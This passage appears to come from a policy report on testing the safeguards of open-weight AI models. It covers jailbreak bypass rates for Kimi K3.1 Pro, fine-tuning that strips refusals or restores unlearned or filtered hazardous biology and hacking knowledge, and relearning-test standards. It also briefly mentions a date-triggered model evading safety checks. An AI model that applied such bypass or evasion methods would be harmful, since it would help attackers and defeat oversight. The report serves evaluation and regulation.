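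UK AISI had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison, but it ran K3.1 Pro as released, and the model refused no requests. Moonshot overlooks this difference in its comparison with closed models. Because Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, an equally capable open-weight model gives many people an ability they did not have before.

### Compliance with harmful requests

K3.1 Pro does refuse when someone openly asks for help with an attack. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that in tests for FAR.AI, the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. After the researchers bypassed its safeguards, it gave harmful help with up to 99.4% of requests. They published this on 9 November, within days of the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights.

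The refusals therefore cover a narrower range of tasks than the 0.3% figure suggests. UK AISI's hacking exercises triggered no refusals, perhaps because a staged task on a simulated network looks like legitimate security work. K3.1 Pro refuses direct questions about chemistry and biology almost every time, so testing only the released version could give a very misleading score in those fields.

Under the method used for the Llama models, bypassing K3.1 Pro's safeguards would raise its dangerous capability score from almost zero to nearly its full accuracy. If the model could answer 80% of hazardous biology questions correctly, its score would go from 0.80 × 0.003 = 0.2% to 0.80 × 0.994 = 79.5%. The 80% is invented, because Struppek and colleagues measured the share of requests that got harmful help, not accuracy on a knowledge test. Still, their result shows that a user may not need to train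 the model to get most of what a helpful-only version would provide.

### Whether fine-tuning would restore the lost hacking skill

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of how far fine-tuning restores the skill Moonshot tried to remove. Moonshot compared two versions it had trained itself, FAR.AI measured whether the model would comply, and UK AISI measured how well the released version could attack a network. None of these results shows how much training an attacker would need to raise the score from 81% back to 90.5%.

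There are reasons to expect that it could be done. Moonshot kept the general coding skills that hacking depends on, and plenty of security material is publicly available. Because K3.1 Pro started from K3, it probably also retained whatever K3 had learned about security in its initial training. However, retraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a lot of hardware and expertise, so the $500 reported for K2.5 is a poor guide to the cost. Experiments on filtered training data have used much smaller models.

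Some attackers might retry the released model instead of fine-tuning it. If every task were equally difficult and each attempt independent, the released model would solve about 94% of the tasks in five attempts, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. In practice it would need more attempts, because neither assumption holds exactly.

Outsiders could fine-tune K3.1 Pro and see whether it improved on a public test such as ExploitBench. They could not easily tell whether they had restored the removed skill or taught the model something new, because Moonshot has not published the unfiltered version or its own test. Moonshot has both, along with the data it removed. It could train the released model on some of that data, use a larger set of tasks, and report how much training it took to close the gap with the unfiltered version.

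## How much fine-tuning restores knowledge removed in training

Researchers have run relearning tests on models much smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, mostly with biology knowledge. In most of these tests, knowledge developers had tried to erase after training came back almost immediately. Knowledge they had kept out of the training data took far longer to restore, though the cost was still low.

### Refusal training, unlearning and filtering

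Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, unlearning is meant to erase it after it has been learned, and filtering keeps the relevant text out of the training data. All three can produce the same low test score. Che and colleagues started with a Llama 3 model that correctly answered 70% of the questions on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. After unlearning, the best version from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%, and guessing would give about 25%. Models trained without the relevant text also score close to chance on some versions of the test, as would a model that could answer every question but refused most of them.

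A helpful-only version would show which failures were refusals, but it couldn't distinguish a model that had unlearned the knowledge from one whose training data had been filtered, because both give wrong answers without refusing. Fine-tuning can distinguish them because a little training tends to restore knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a model that never had the knowledge must learn it from the new material.

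Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes a clever version of this test. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost, then asked about other facts that nobody could work out from the first set. The training could not have taught the models those answers, so any that came back must have been in the weights all along. They measured the result with a recovery rate:

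recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

For knowledge from the models' original training, the recovery rate was above 88% in every test. Deeb and Roger concluded that unlearning had hidden most of the information rather than removed it.

The formula somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 70% and the unlearned model scores 62% after fine-tuning, the recovery rate is 62 ÷ 70 = 89%. But a model that had recovered nothing would still score about 25% on four-option questions by guessing, for a recovery rate of 36%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives a fairer rate of (62 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25) = 82%.

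### Reading a relearning curve

In a full relearning test, the testers pause the training at intervals, measure the skill each time, and plot the score against the data, steps or computing power used. In an invented example, three models all score 25% at release, while the same model without any safeguard scores 70%.

| Safeguard | At release | After 1 million tokens | After 10 million | After 100 million | After 300 million |
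|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 25% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Unlearning | 25% | 55% | 68% | 70% | 70% |
| Filtering | 25% | 26% | 33% | 50% | 65% |

One comparison the curve needs is with a model trained on the unfiltered data, which shows what full recovery would look like. Without it, testers can see a score rise but can't tell how much of the lost skill has returned. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Pannu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left the genomes of many viruses out of its training data. The fine-tuning improved some of the abilities that the filter was meant to limit, but no unfiltered Evo 2 exists to compare the result with.

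The other comparison is a model that never had the skill, which shows how fast a model learns the material from scratch. If an unlearned model improves no faster than this one, the unlearning has worked about as well as it could. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports a method whose best version stayed close to the model that never had the skill throughout fine-tuning. However, the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with only a tenth of the removed material, so a more determined attacker might have done better.

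Fast recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge was there all along. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model recovers in a single step even though the relevant data had no part in its training. How quickly a model learns something also depends on the rest of its training. A regulator may not need to settle where the knowledge came from, since an attacker cares only about how hard it is to get. But the example means that someone has to measure how quickly the model recovers, because a description of the developer's filter doesn't show that recovery will be slow.

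### The model-tampering study

Che and colleagues compared attacks through the prompt with attacks on the model itself, which they call tampering. They saved eight versions of Llama 3 from each of eight unlearning methods and added one public model, for 65 models in all. They tested these models with five attacks that search for effective prompts and six that tamper with the model, by fine-tuning it or by altering its weights or internal activity in other ways.

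The results for the unmodified model and four of the eight methods were:

| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
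| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The best of five prompt attacks raised the score of a model trained with representation rerouting by only 2 points, while tampering raised it by 40. A tester who used only prompts would therefore have greatly overestimated how well the method worked. Tampering restored the score of a model trained with erasure of language memory to 71%, the same score the unmodified model reached under the same kinds of attack.

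Fine-tuning was especially effective. It never took more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Tamper attack resistance withstood fine-tuning much better, but the resulting models could barely hold a conversation. Developers have little use for a safeguard that ruins the model, so a relearning score needs to be reported with a measure of general ability.

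Later work mostly agrees that fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), nearly all of the WMDP-Bio performance returned within 200 steps, and none of the methods tested was robust. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text undid the older methods. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of one model's hazardous abilities. According to the survey, the paper that reported this experiment concluded that unlearning is not meaningfully more robust than safety fine-tuning, since both mainly obscure what a model knows.

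Unlearning may still be worthwhile for a closed model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* points out that a company with a fine-tuning service could cheaply reapply the unlearning each time a customer retrains the model. A company that has published the weights cannot do this.

### Using tampering to anticipate other attacks

The tampering study is also relevant to developers of closed models, who can't test every prompt but want to know how much knowledge an unforeseen one could recover. Che and colleagues used their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for unforeseen prompts and checked whether fine-tuning gave a cautious estimate of that amount. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack.

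The researchers then repeated the comparison with a private attack from UK AISI, which most of the team had no access to. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. This is probably the more realistic test, because the researchers could not have adjusted their methods to an attack they hadn't seen.

A developer could therefore fine-tune a closed model to get a rough, conservative estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract, even if customers can't fine-tune it. The estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit, since five of the 65 models were exceptions. The evidence is also weaker than 65 independent models would provide, because all of them came from the same Llama model and most were snapshots from the same eight training runs. The researchers found a similar pattern in nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, but that was too few to establish how closely the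 two kinds of attack were related.

### Deep Ignorance: filtering a language model

Filtering is much harder to study than unlearning because researchers have to train each model from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens each. One used all the data. For the others, they searched the data for documents with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats.

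The strong filter removed every flagged document, or 8 to 9% of the total. A weaker version used a second program to check the flagged documents in the last part of training, and kept about half of them. This check used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Neither filter noticeably reduced the models' other abilities.

Someone who knows no biology can get 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a format in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models scored at chance in that harder format.

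The models were fine-tuned on two passes through 24,453 documents about the removed subject, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not affect the filtered models, but it quickly undid those safeguards.

The University of Oxford's publicity for the study (2025) quoted Casper as saying that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, writing that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expected good training material to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests had cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous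 material could be harder to assemble because it would require rarer expertise.

### The UK institute's protein-model study

A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Scientists use such models for tasks like predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some have left viral data out of training to limit misuse. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested that safeguard for the UK AI Security Institute in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

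The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a popular model. For each size, they trained one version on unfiltered data and several on filtered data. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the loosest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. They measured how well each model filled in missing amino acids, predicted the effects of mutations, and identified which parts of a protein touch despite being far apart in its sequence.

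Filtering reduced how much the models' predictions about viral mutations improved with size. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered version improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, while the filtered version improved by 0.071, about a third as much. On other proteins, the two versions improved almost equally. The harm to viral predictions was uneven, however. In the largest models, retroviruses were the only viral family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had worsened predictions of mutation effects.

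Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored the models to the level of their unfiltered counterparts. For the largest model, full recovery on the missing-amino-acid task took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (1 exaFLOP is 10^18 calculations), which would cost $47 to $79 in rented computing. The retrained models lost very little of their skill with other proteins.

Training on data that the filter had allowed could also restore part of the ability. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model to predict mutation effects in non-viral proteins, its viral predictions improved too, closing 63% of the original gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so it remained better. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, unrelated text had no effect. The results may differ because predicting mutations is a general skill, while answering a question about a particular virus depends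 on particular facts.

### Why the two filtering studies sound so different

O'Brien and colleagues called filtering state-of-the-art protection against tampering. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that it was not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) uses the softer phrase "not necessarily durable". Yet the amounts of training involved were quite similar:

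| | O'Brien and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters, text | 3 billion parameters, proteins |
| Original training | 550 billion tokens | 315 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning | About 305 million tokens | Under 1.4 billion tokens |
| Computing for fine-tuning | Roughly 13 exaFLOPs | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |
| Cost of computing | About $50 | $47 to $79 |

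The 13 exaFLOPs is an estimate from a standard rule of thumb, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The $50 comes from Maiwald and colleagues, who worked out that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. The protein models took more tokens to restore than the language models.

Much of the disagreement arises because the teams compared filtering with different things. Filtering that withstands 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is a great improvement on unlearning, which fails within a few hundred steps at most. The UK AI Security Institute stressed this tenfold advantage in its earlier work on open-weight safeguards. But $80 is a negligible expense for anyone who might seriously attempt to build a biological weapon.

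The availability of data is a bigger difference. Protein sequences are mostly in public databases, so an attacker can download much of what the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of finding and preparing the data out of their estimate. For a language model, an attacker might need text that experts have written or selected, which could cost far more than the computing. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't show how much more, because it used an existing dataset.

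Protein models and language models also need different skills. A protein model is trained and tested on much the same thing, patterns in sequences, so training on more sequences directly improves its score. A language model has to use what it learns from scientific papers to answer questions. Neither study measured whether the restored model could help anyone cause harm.

On the evidence so far, filtering seems worth doing but doesn't by itself justify publishing a dangerous model's weights. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly says that filters on biological models slow or deter attackers but don't block them. It also warns that AI coding assistants can help people remove such safeguards, so attackers' lack of skill would offer less protection.

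### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A critic could fairly say that a regulator can learn little about a frontier release from results at this size.

The best reply comes from studies that compared models of several sizes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Some of their filters removed whole documents, while others removed only the medical words and phrases inside them. Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models. With the most thorough filter, the largest model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000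 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, it did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The protein study also found that filtering had more effect on larger models.

It is less clear how durability changes with model size. In the protein models, the compute needed for full recovery rose from less than half an exaFLOP at 150 million parameters to at least 14 at 3 billion. If models above that size needed no more tokens, the cost would grow in proportion to size, and restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000, which is still cheap for an organised group. The cost could be much higher, because larger protein models also needed more tokens, but nobody has tested this.

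Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training, while the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, so the same amount of fine-tuning was a smaller share of the total, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount.

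Their results also cast some doubt on filtering's tenfold advantage over unlearning. In their largest models, reversing the most thorough filter took 13 times as many tokens as reversing unlearning, but reversing a document filter, the kind used in *Deep Ignorance*, took only 1.5 times as many. The two studies differ in model size, subject, unlearning method and definition of recovery, so they don't contradict each other outright, but a developer can't assume that its own filter will be ten times as durable as unlearning.

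Roughly halving several biology datasets had little visible effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is another reason for caution. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works best when it covers a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. They add that it may be hard to filter out an ability closely tied to a useful one, as offensive hacking is to cyber defence.

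None of this weakens the case for requiring relearning tests. If small models are a poor guide to large ones, the developer of a large model should test that model. The developer has the weights, the computing power and usually the removed data, which outside researchers lack.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

Someone can also give a filtered model the missing information in a document or through a search tool, without fine-tuning it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, because they could still read and use facts they lacked.

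A relearning test doesn't measure how well a model uses information it is given, so a model that takes 10,000 steps to relearn a subject could still be useful to anyone with the right papers. The researchers answer that a person who can find the papers can also read them, so the model adds less. This is reasonable for simple facts, but less so when the papers are too numerous or technical for a novice to understand alone. Browsing accounted for much of the improvement in OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss, which suggests that access to information can matter a great deal.

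Combining safeguards helped somewhat. When the researchers added a method that disrupts the model's handling of dangerous subjects, the filtered models could no longer answer well even with the summary. But no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore report results with and without reference material, both before and after fine-tuning.

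For a closed model, the same weakness can be an advantage, because the company could keep the hazardous knowledge out of the model and give trusted scientists access to it through a separate database.

### What a standard would have to fix

The designer of a relearning test chooses how much fine-tuning the simulated attacker does. In the invented example above, a developer that stopped after 10 million tokens would report that its filtered model had reached only 33%, while a critic who continued to 300 million would report 65%. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a pass or fail result on its own mostly reflects how much fine-tuning the tester did.

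Publishing the whole curve largely solves this problem, because readers can then apply their own idea of a realistic attacker. The testers must still continue until the skill has returned or until they reach a budget that someone else has set. For results from different developers to be comparable, a standard would have to settle several other choices too:

| Choice | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Test questions | Shortcuts such as picking the longest answer can hide the effect of a safeguard |
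| Definition of recovery | A model may regain half of the lost skill long before it regains all of it |
| Unit of effort | One step covered about 30,000 tokens in *Deep Ignorance* and 262,000 in the protein study |
| Training material | Material close to the test restores the score faster, and may be expensive to obtain |
| Number of runs | Results vary by chance from one training run to the next |
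| General ability | A safeguard can look durable because it has broken the model |

The definition of recovery has already caused confusion. O'Brien and colleagues describe 10,000 steps as the amount of training their models resisted, while Maiwald and colleagues cite the same figure as the amount needed to recover the lost performance. A standard could avoid this by requiring reports of the effort needed to regain 50%, 90% and 100% of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. Because steps vary widely in size, it should also require tokens and total computing power, with the cost of data listed separately.

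The strength of the training method is harder to standardise. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares several settings and finds that some recover no knowledge from any model, while others badly damage every model's general ability. Any safeguard would look durable if tested with such settings. Testers could guard against this by first running their method on a model whose safeguard is known to be weak. If that doesn't restore the knowledge, the method is faulty and can't be used to judge a stronger safeguard. They should then try several settings and report the most effective one, since an attacker would also look for the setting that works best.

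Repeating the fine-tuning takes fairly little compute. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports the average number of steps over three runs and the spread, which is a sensible minimum. Repeating the original training takes much more compute. The protein researchers had the resources to train each model only once, so some of the differences they found between model sizes may be due to chance.

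An unfiltered twin is the most expensive item, because for a frontier model it could mean paying for the whole training run again. Moonshot had one for K3.1 Pro only because it filtered a later stage of training. A developer that filters from the start could train two much smaller models, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, and use the gap between them to estimate what the full-sized model has lost. It would still fine-tune the full-sized model, and if the estimate was uncertain, it could report the raw scores at each stage without claiming to know when recovery was complete.

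An unfiltered twin, the removed data and the retrained model are also hazards. Maiwald and colleagues published their results but withheld the models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code. A standard could likewise make the curve and the costs public and restrict the details to a regulator or an approved evaluator.

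## What the cases show about upper bounds and cost

The table compares how the main models discussed so far were tested. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1, it covers only the work on biological and chemical weapons.

| Model | Tester | Version tested | Attacker assumed | Main result | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Helpful-only and fine-tuned | Skilled team with at least $1 million for computing | Weaker than o3 overall; level with or slightly above rival open models in biology | Supported release |
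| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Final version and an earlier helpful-only one | People with basic training; well-resourced teams | May cross CB-1, does not cross CB-2 | Existing safeguards stayed |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Released and helpful-only | Novices; experts | High as a precaution, not Critical | Set the biology rating |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | Helpful-only | Someone who removes refusals | No new help beyond existing open models | Supported release |
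| Code World Model | Meta | Released | Users who are not experts in language models | Hacking scores close to those of older open models | Supported the view that it added little risk |
| Kimi K2.5 | Outside researchers | Refusals removed | Someone with under $500 | Refusals gone in about ten hours | None, because the weights were already public |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | As supplied | None specified | Better at hacking than earlier open models, behind the best closed ones | None reported |
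| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Trained with and without security data | None specified | 90.5% with the data, 81.0% without | Moonshot published the filtered version |

Refusals obscured models' capabilities on some biology tests but had almost no effect on hacking tests. gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused, and Astra's refusals made its score on another uncertain, somewhere between 63% and 90%. gpt-oss, K3 and K3.1 Pro refused almost no hacking tasks.

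The cases differ most in how much further training helped. Training on a few hundred hacking exercises barely improved gpt-oss, whereas Moonshot's post-training raised K3 from 33.3% to 90.5% on a different test. The results are compatible, because Moonshot started with a stronger model and trained it far more. But a developer that sees little change after fine-tuning its model may not have trained it enough.

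No developer in the table reported cancelling a release because of its tests. Moonshot came closest, by changing the model it published. Perhaps none of the models was dangerous enough to hold back. But OpenAI hasn't published its thresholds and Thinking Machines hasn't published its weapons scores, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped either release.

### What "upper bound" means

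A test score shows that someone got a model to perform at least that well. To call the score an upper bound, a developer also has to argue that the people it is worried about won't get better performance from the model. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a way of producing such an upper bound for particular models in a particular setting. The tester chooses a measure of harm, builds a safer substitute task, gets the best performance it can on that task, and estimates what the result implies for the real harm. Fine-tuning improves only the performance on the substitute task, so the bound can still be wrong if the task or the final estimate is poor.

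Tse and colleagues describe ordinary question-and-answer tests as a lower limit on a model's worst behaviour, and tests that modify the model as giving "tighter upper bounds". A fine-tuned model's score is usually closer to the maximum than the released model's score, but another team might still achieve a higher one.

### Why a fine-tuned score can be too low

OpenAI used a small dataset and simple software in its gpt-oss tests, and other testers will face similar limits. Even a standard fine-tuning attack involves many choices of data, settings and length, and Casper and colleagues write that nobody yet knows which combinations a tester has to try. They also cite work in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model well above its advertised performance. If a team tries three approaches and finds no improvement, a fourth may still work.

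Methods also improve after release. Redwood Research therefore distinguishes fixed deployments, where the model and everything around it stay the same, from changing ones. In a fixed deployment, the developer can compare its testers with the attackers they stand in for. If it employs 100 full-time contractors, they probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try, and each is probably more skilled. Their best result is then a reasonable upper bound on what a lone terrorist could do now.

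If training methods and software can improve during a deployment, the testers would have to match the work of everyone who later improves them. Redwood Research thinks a developer probably can't do that for the whole machine-learning research community. It suggests forecasting improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance, so that each round covers a short period in which little changes. Reading the same published research as the attackers helps the testers keep up.

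This works for a closed model as long as the weights stay secure, because the developer can respond to a worrying result. Suppose a model scores 60 after fine-tuning, the danger threshold is 70, and better methods add 5 points a year. The developer of a closed model has about two years to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can also repeat the tests, and the results may help it warn others or plan its next release. But the published model still reaches the threshold after about two years.

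Nobody has a good estimate of that yearly rate. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate it by converting each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. In their preliminary write-up, they gave only very rough estimates and concluded that the existing data was insufficient. One of the main things they were unsure about was how well different improvements combine. A developer that adds a safety margin for future methods therefore mostly has to guess its size.

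Progress in closed models can also make older open ones more dangerous. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's outputs recovered about 40% of the capability gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier one. A developer that tests an open-weight model today can't train it on the outputs of closed models that don't exist yet.

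### Why it can be too high

Training sometimes teaches a skill instead of revealing one. Redwood Research gives the example of testing whether a model could evade safety checks by behaving differently when it sees a particular date. If the developer trains the model to do that, it will probably learn to, as even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, probably could. The result can't show whether the model had the skill before the training.

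This objection is weaker for misuse, because an attacker can also teach a model new skills. If the attacker could do the same training, the higher score is the relevant one. The score becomes misleading when the model has learned patterns specific to one test, such as the kinds of mistakes its writers tend to insert. OpenAI took this risk with gpt-oss when it created training material on finding errors in laboratory protocols, a task that was also in one of its tests. The model still scored below the experts, so if it did learn such patterns, its real ability was even further below theirs.

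Testers may also have data and expertise that attackers lack. A criminal group would not have the training methods or private biology datasets that OpenAI used on gpt-oss, so the fine-tuned model's scores probably overstate what such a group could achieve by itself. The scores are a better guide to what a hostile state or a rival AI company could do.

A model that scores higher may also add little real danger. Suppose a weapons project has five steps, all of which must succeed. A novice has a 50% chance at one step and a 30% chance at each of the others. If a fine-tuned model raises the 50% to 90%, the chance of completing the project rises from about 0.4% (0.5 × 0.3⁴) to about 0.7% (0.9 × 0.3⁴). The risk nearly doubles, which is serious when the harm is severe, but the novice will still almost certainly fail. A model that helped with all five steps would raise the risk far more, but a test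 of one step can't show whether a model helps with the others.

Trials with people give somewhat better evidence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a March 2026 trial in which novices answered biosecurity questions with either AI models or only internet search. Those with the models were about four times as accurate. The trial measured what people achieved with AI, which an automated test can't do. But answering questions is very different from doing laboratory work, and running such a trial on every fine-tuned version would be slow and expensive.

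The same score can therefore overestimate what a novice with a laptop could get from the model and underestimate what a state laboratory could. It makes more sense to report the score as one team's result, with a description of the team and the data, time and money it used, than to call it the model's maximum.

### Held-out tasks and stated attacker budgets

Testers can reduce the risk of an inflated score by keeping some tasks out of training. For gpt-oss, OpenAI held back the professional hacking challenges and used a separate public set to decide when to stop training. Its test on unpublished laboratory protocols used 52 of the more than 100 that scientists submitted from their own work. Twelve independent experts with doctorates answered the test's questions to provide a human baseline.

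Held-out tasks show that a model hasn't just memorised the answers. They protect less well against a model learning the style of a test, because the same people usually write the training and test questions. A tester could check for this with a second test written by different people. If training adds 15 points on the first test and only 3 on the second, most of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the first test. Held-out tasks also don't show how test scores relate to real harm.

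Stating the attacker's resources makes it easier to judge whether a score is too high or too low for a given threat. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of 12 developers in April 2026 and found that many described attackers vaguely, with labels such as "well-resourced", or not at all. Magic, which develops coding models, gave one of the clearest descriptions, of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published little on the subject, although outsiders can retrain their models freely.

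Zhang proposes that, before testing, developers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly register their analysis plan before a trial, which makes it harder to adjust the plan to suit the result. The details affect the score, since an attacker with a few days might get five attempts at a task, while one with months might get 100.

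A developer could still choose a conveniently weak attacker. The RAND Corporation's work on weight theft includes a category for a single security professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000. If a developer tested an open-weight model only against that kind of attacker and said so, the test would be inadequate, but readers could see the problem. Dollar budgets go out of date as computing gets cheaper, so developers should also state the amount of computing.

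Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with one powerful computer, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. For an open-weight model, the score from the strongest plausible group matters most, because that group can share its retrained version with the others. Scores for weaker groups still help estimate how soon a dangerous version might appear and how many people could make one.

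### Comparing models on equal terms

A developer that claims its model adds little risk has to compare it with what attackers already have. If it fine-tunes only its own model, it is comparing an attacker's version of one model with the public version of another. In an invented example, a developer gives a new open model and an older one the same training:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
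|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| Older open model | 40 | 62 | 22 |
| New model's lead | 15 | 3 | |

The apparent advantage falls from 15 points to 3. If the developer had fine-tuned only the new model, it would have compared 65 with 40 and reported a lead of 25 points. On a test of 100 questions, a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, so this test would give little reason to think the release helps an attacker who can already retrain the older model.

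The lead could also widen. If the new model had gained 22 points and the older one 10, the scores would be 77 and 50, a lead of 27. A developer can't tell from the scores before fine-tuning which will happen.

Both models can still be dangerous when they are treated equally. If the danger threshold is 60, both models cross it only after fine-tuning. The marginal risk looks smaller than the original scores suggested, but the absolute risk looks greater, so developers need to consider both, as Wallace and colleagues advise.

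Testers should treat models equally by giving each one similar training data, computing power, tools and numbers of attempts, but they should adjust the training settings to each model because settings that suit one may damage another. CAISI's comparison of Kimi K3 with American models fell short of this standard. CAISI estimated K3's overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks, while its estimates for the other models used more tests and covered more kinds of hacking. It gave K3 a wider margin of error to reflect this. It also switched off safeguards only on the American models, though this probably made little difference.

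A fair comparison costs more because the developer has to fine-tune the comparison models as well as the new one. With three comparison models, that means four training projects, and OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to do this for every comparison model. A developer could instead fine-tune only the strongest older model. A public institute could also fine-tune each leading open model and share the scores with every developer, though it would have to repeat the work as methods improved.

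### What the tests cost

Removing refusals, maximising a dangerous skill and running a relearning test can all involve fine-tuning, but their costs are very different.

| Work | Documented cost | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Under $500 for Kimi K2.5; under $200 for a large Llama 2 model | Repeating the tests and checking for lost ability |
| Maximising a skill | OpenAI published no total for gpt-oss | Expert data, staff, computing and failed attempts |
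| Relearning test | $47 to $79 in computing for a protein model; about $50 for a language model | Hazardous material, repeated runs and an unfiltered comparison model |

For a very large model, renting hardware may cost more than the published figures for removing refusals. Running the uncompressed version of Inkling takes 16 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Thinking Machines. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, a week of testing would cost about $8,000. Retraining a model needs more memory than running it, so the total could be several times higher. But a company that has just trained a model of this size already has the hardware, and the expense is small compared with that of the original training.

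The cost of maximising a skill is much less certain. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, but they did not report what OpenAI spent. Magic's $1 million and RAND's $10,000 are also figures for attackers, so none of these is an estimate of what a testing rule would cost a developer. To claim that it matched a $1 million attacker, a tester may have to spend a similar amount, though it could reasonably stop earlier if more training no longer raises the score.

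Specialist data can be a large expense, in addition to the infrastructure and expertise that OpenAI said few outsiders have. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, about 5% of the estimated $4.2 million cost of gpt-oss's initial training. Developers could lower the cost per model by sharing such material and reusing it on several models. They would eventually have to replace it, as the questions become too easy for newer models or end up in ordinary training data.

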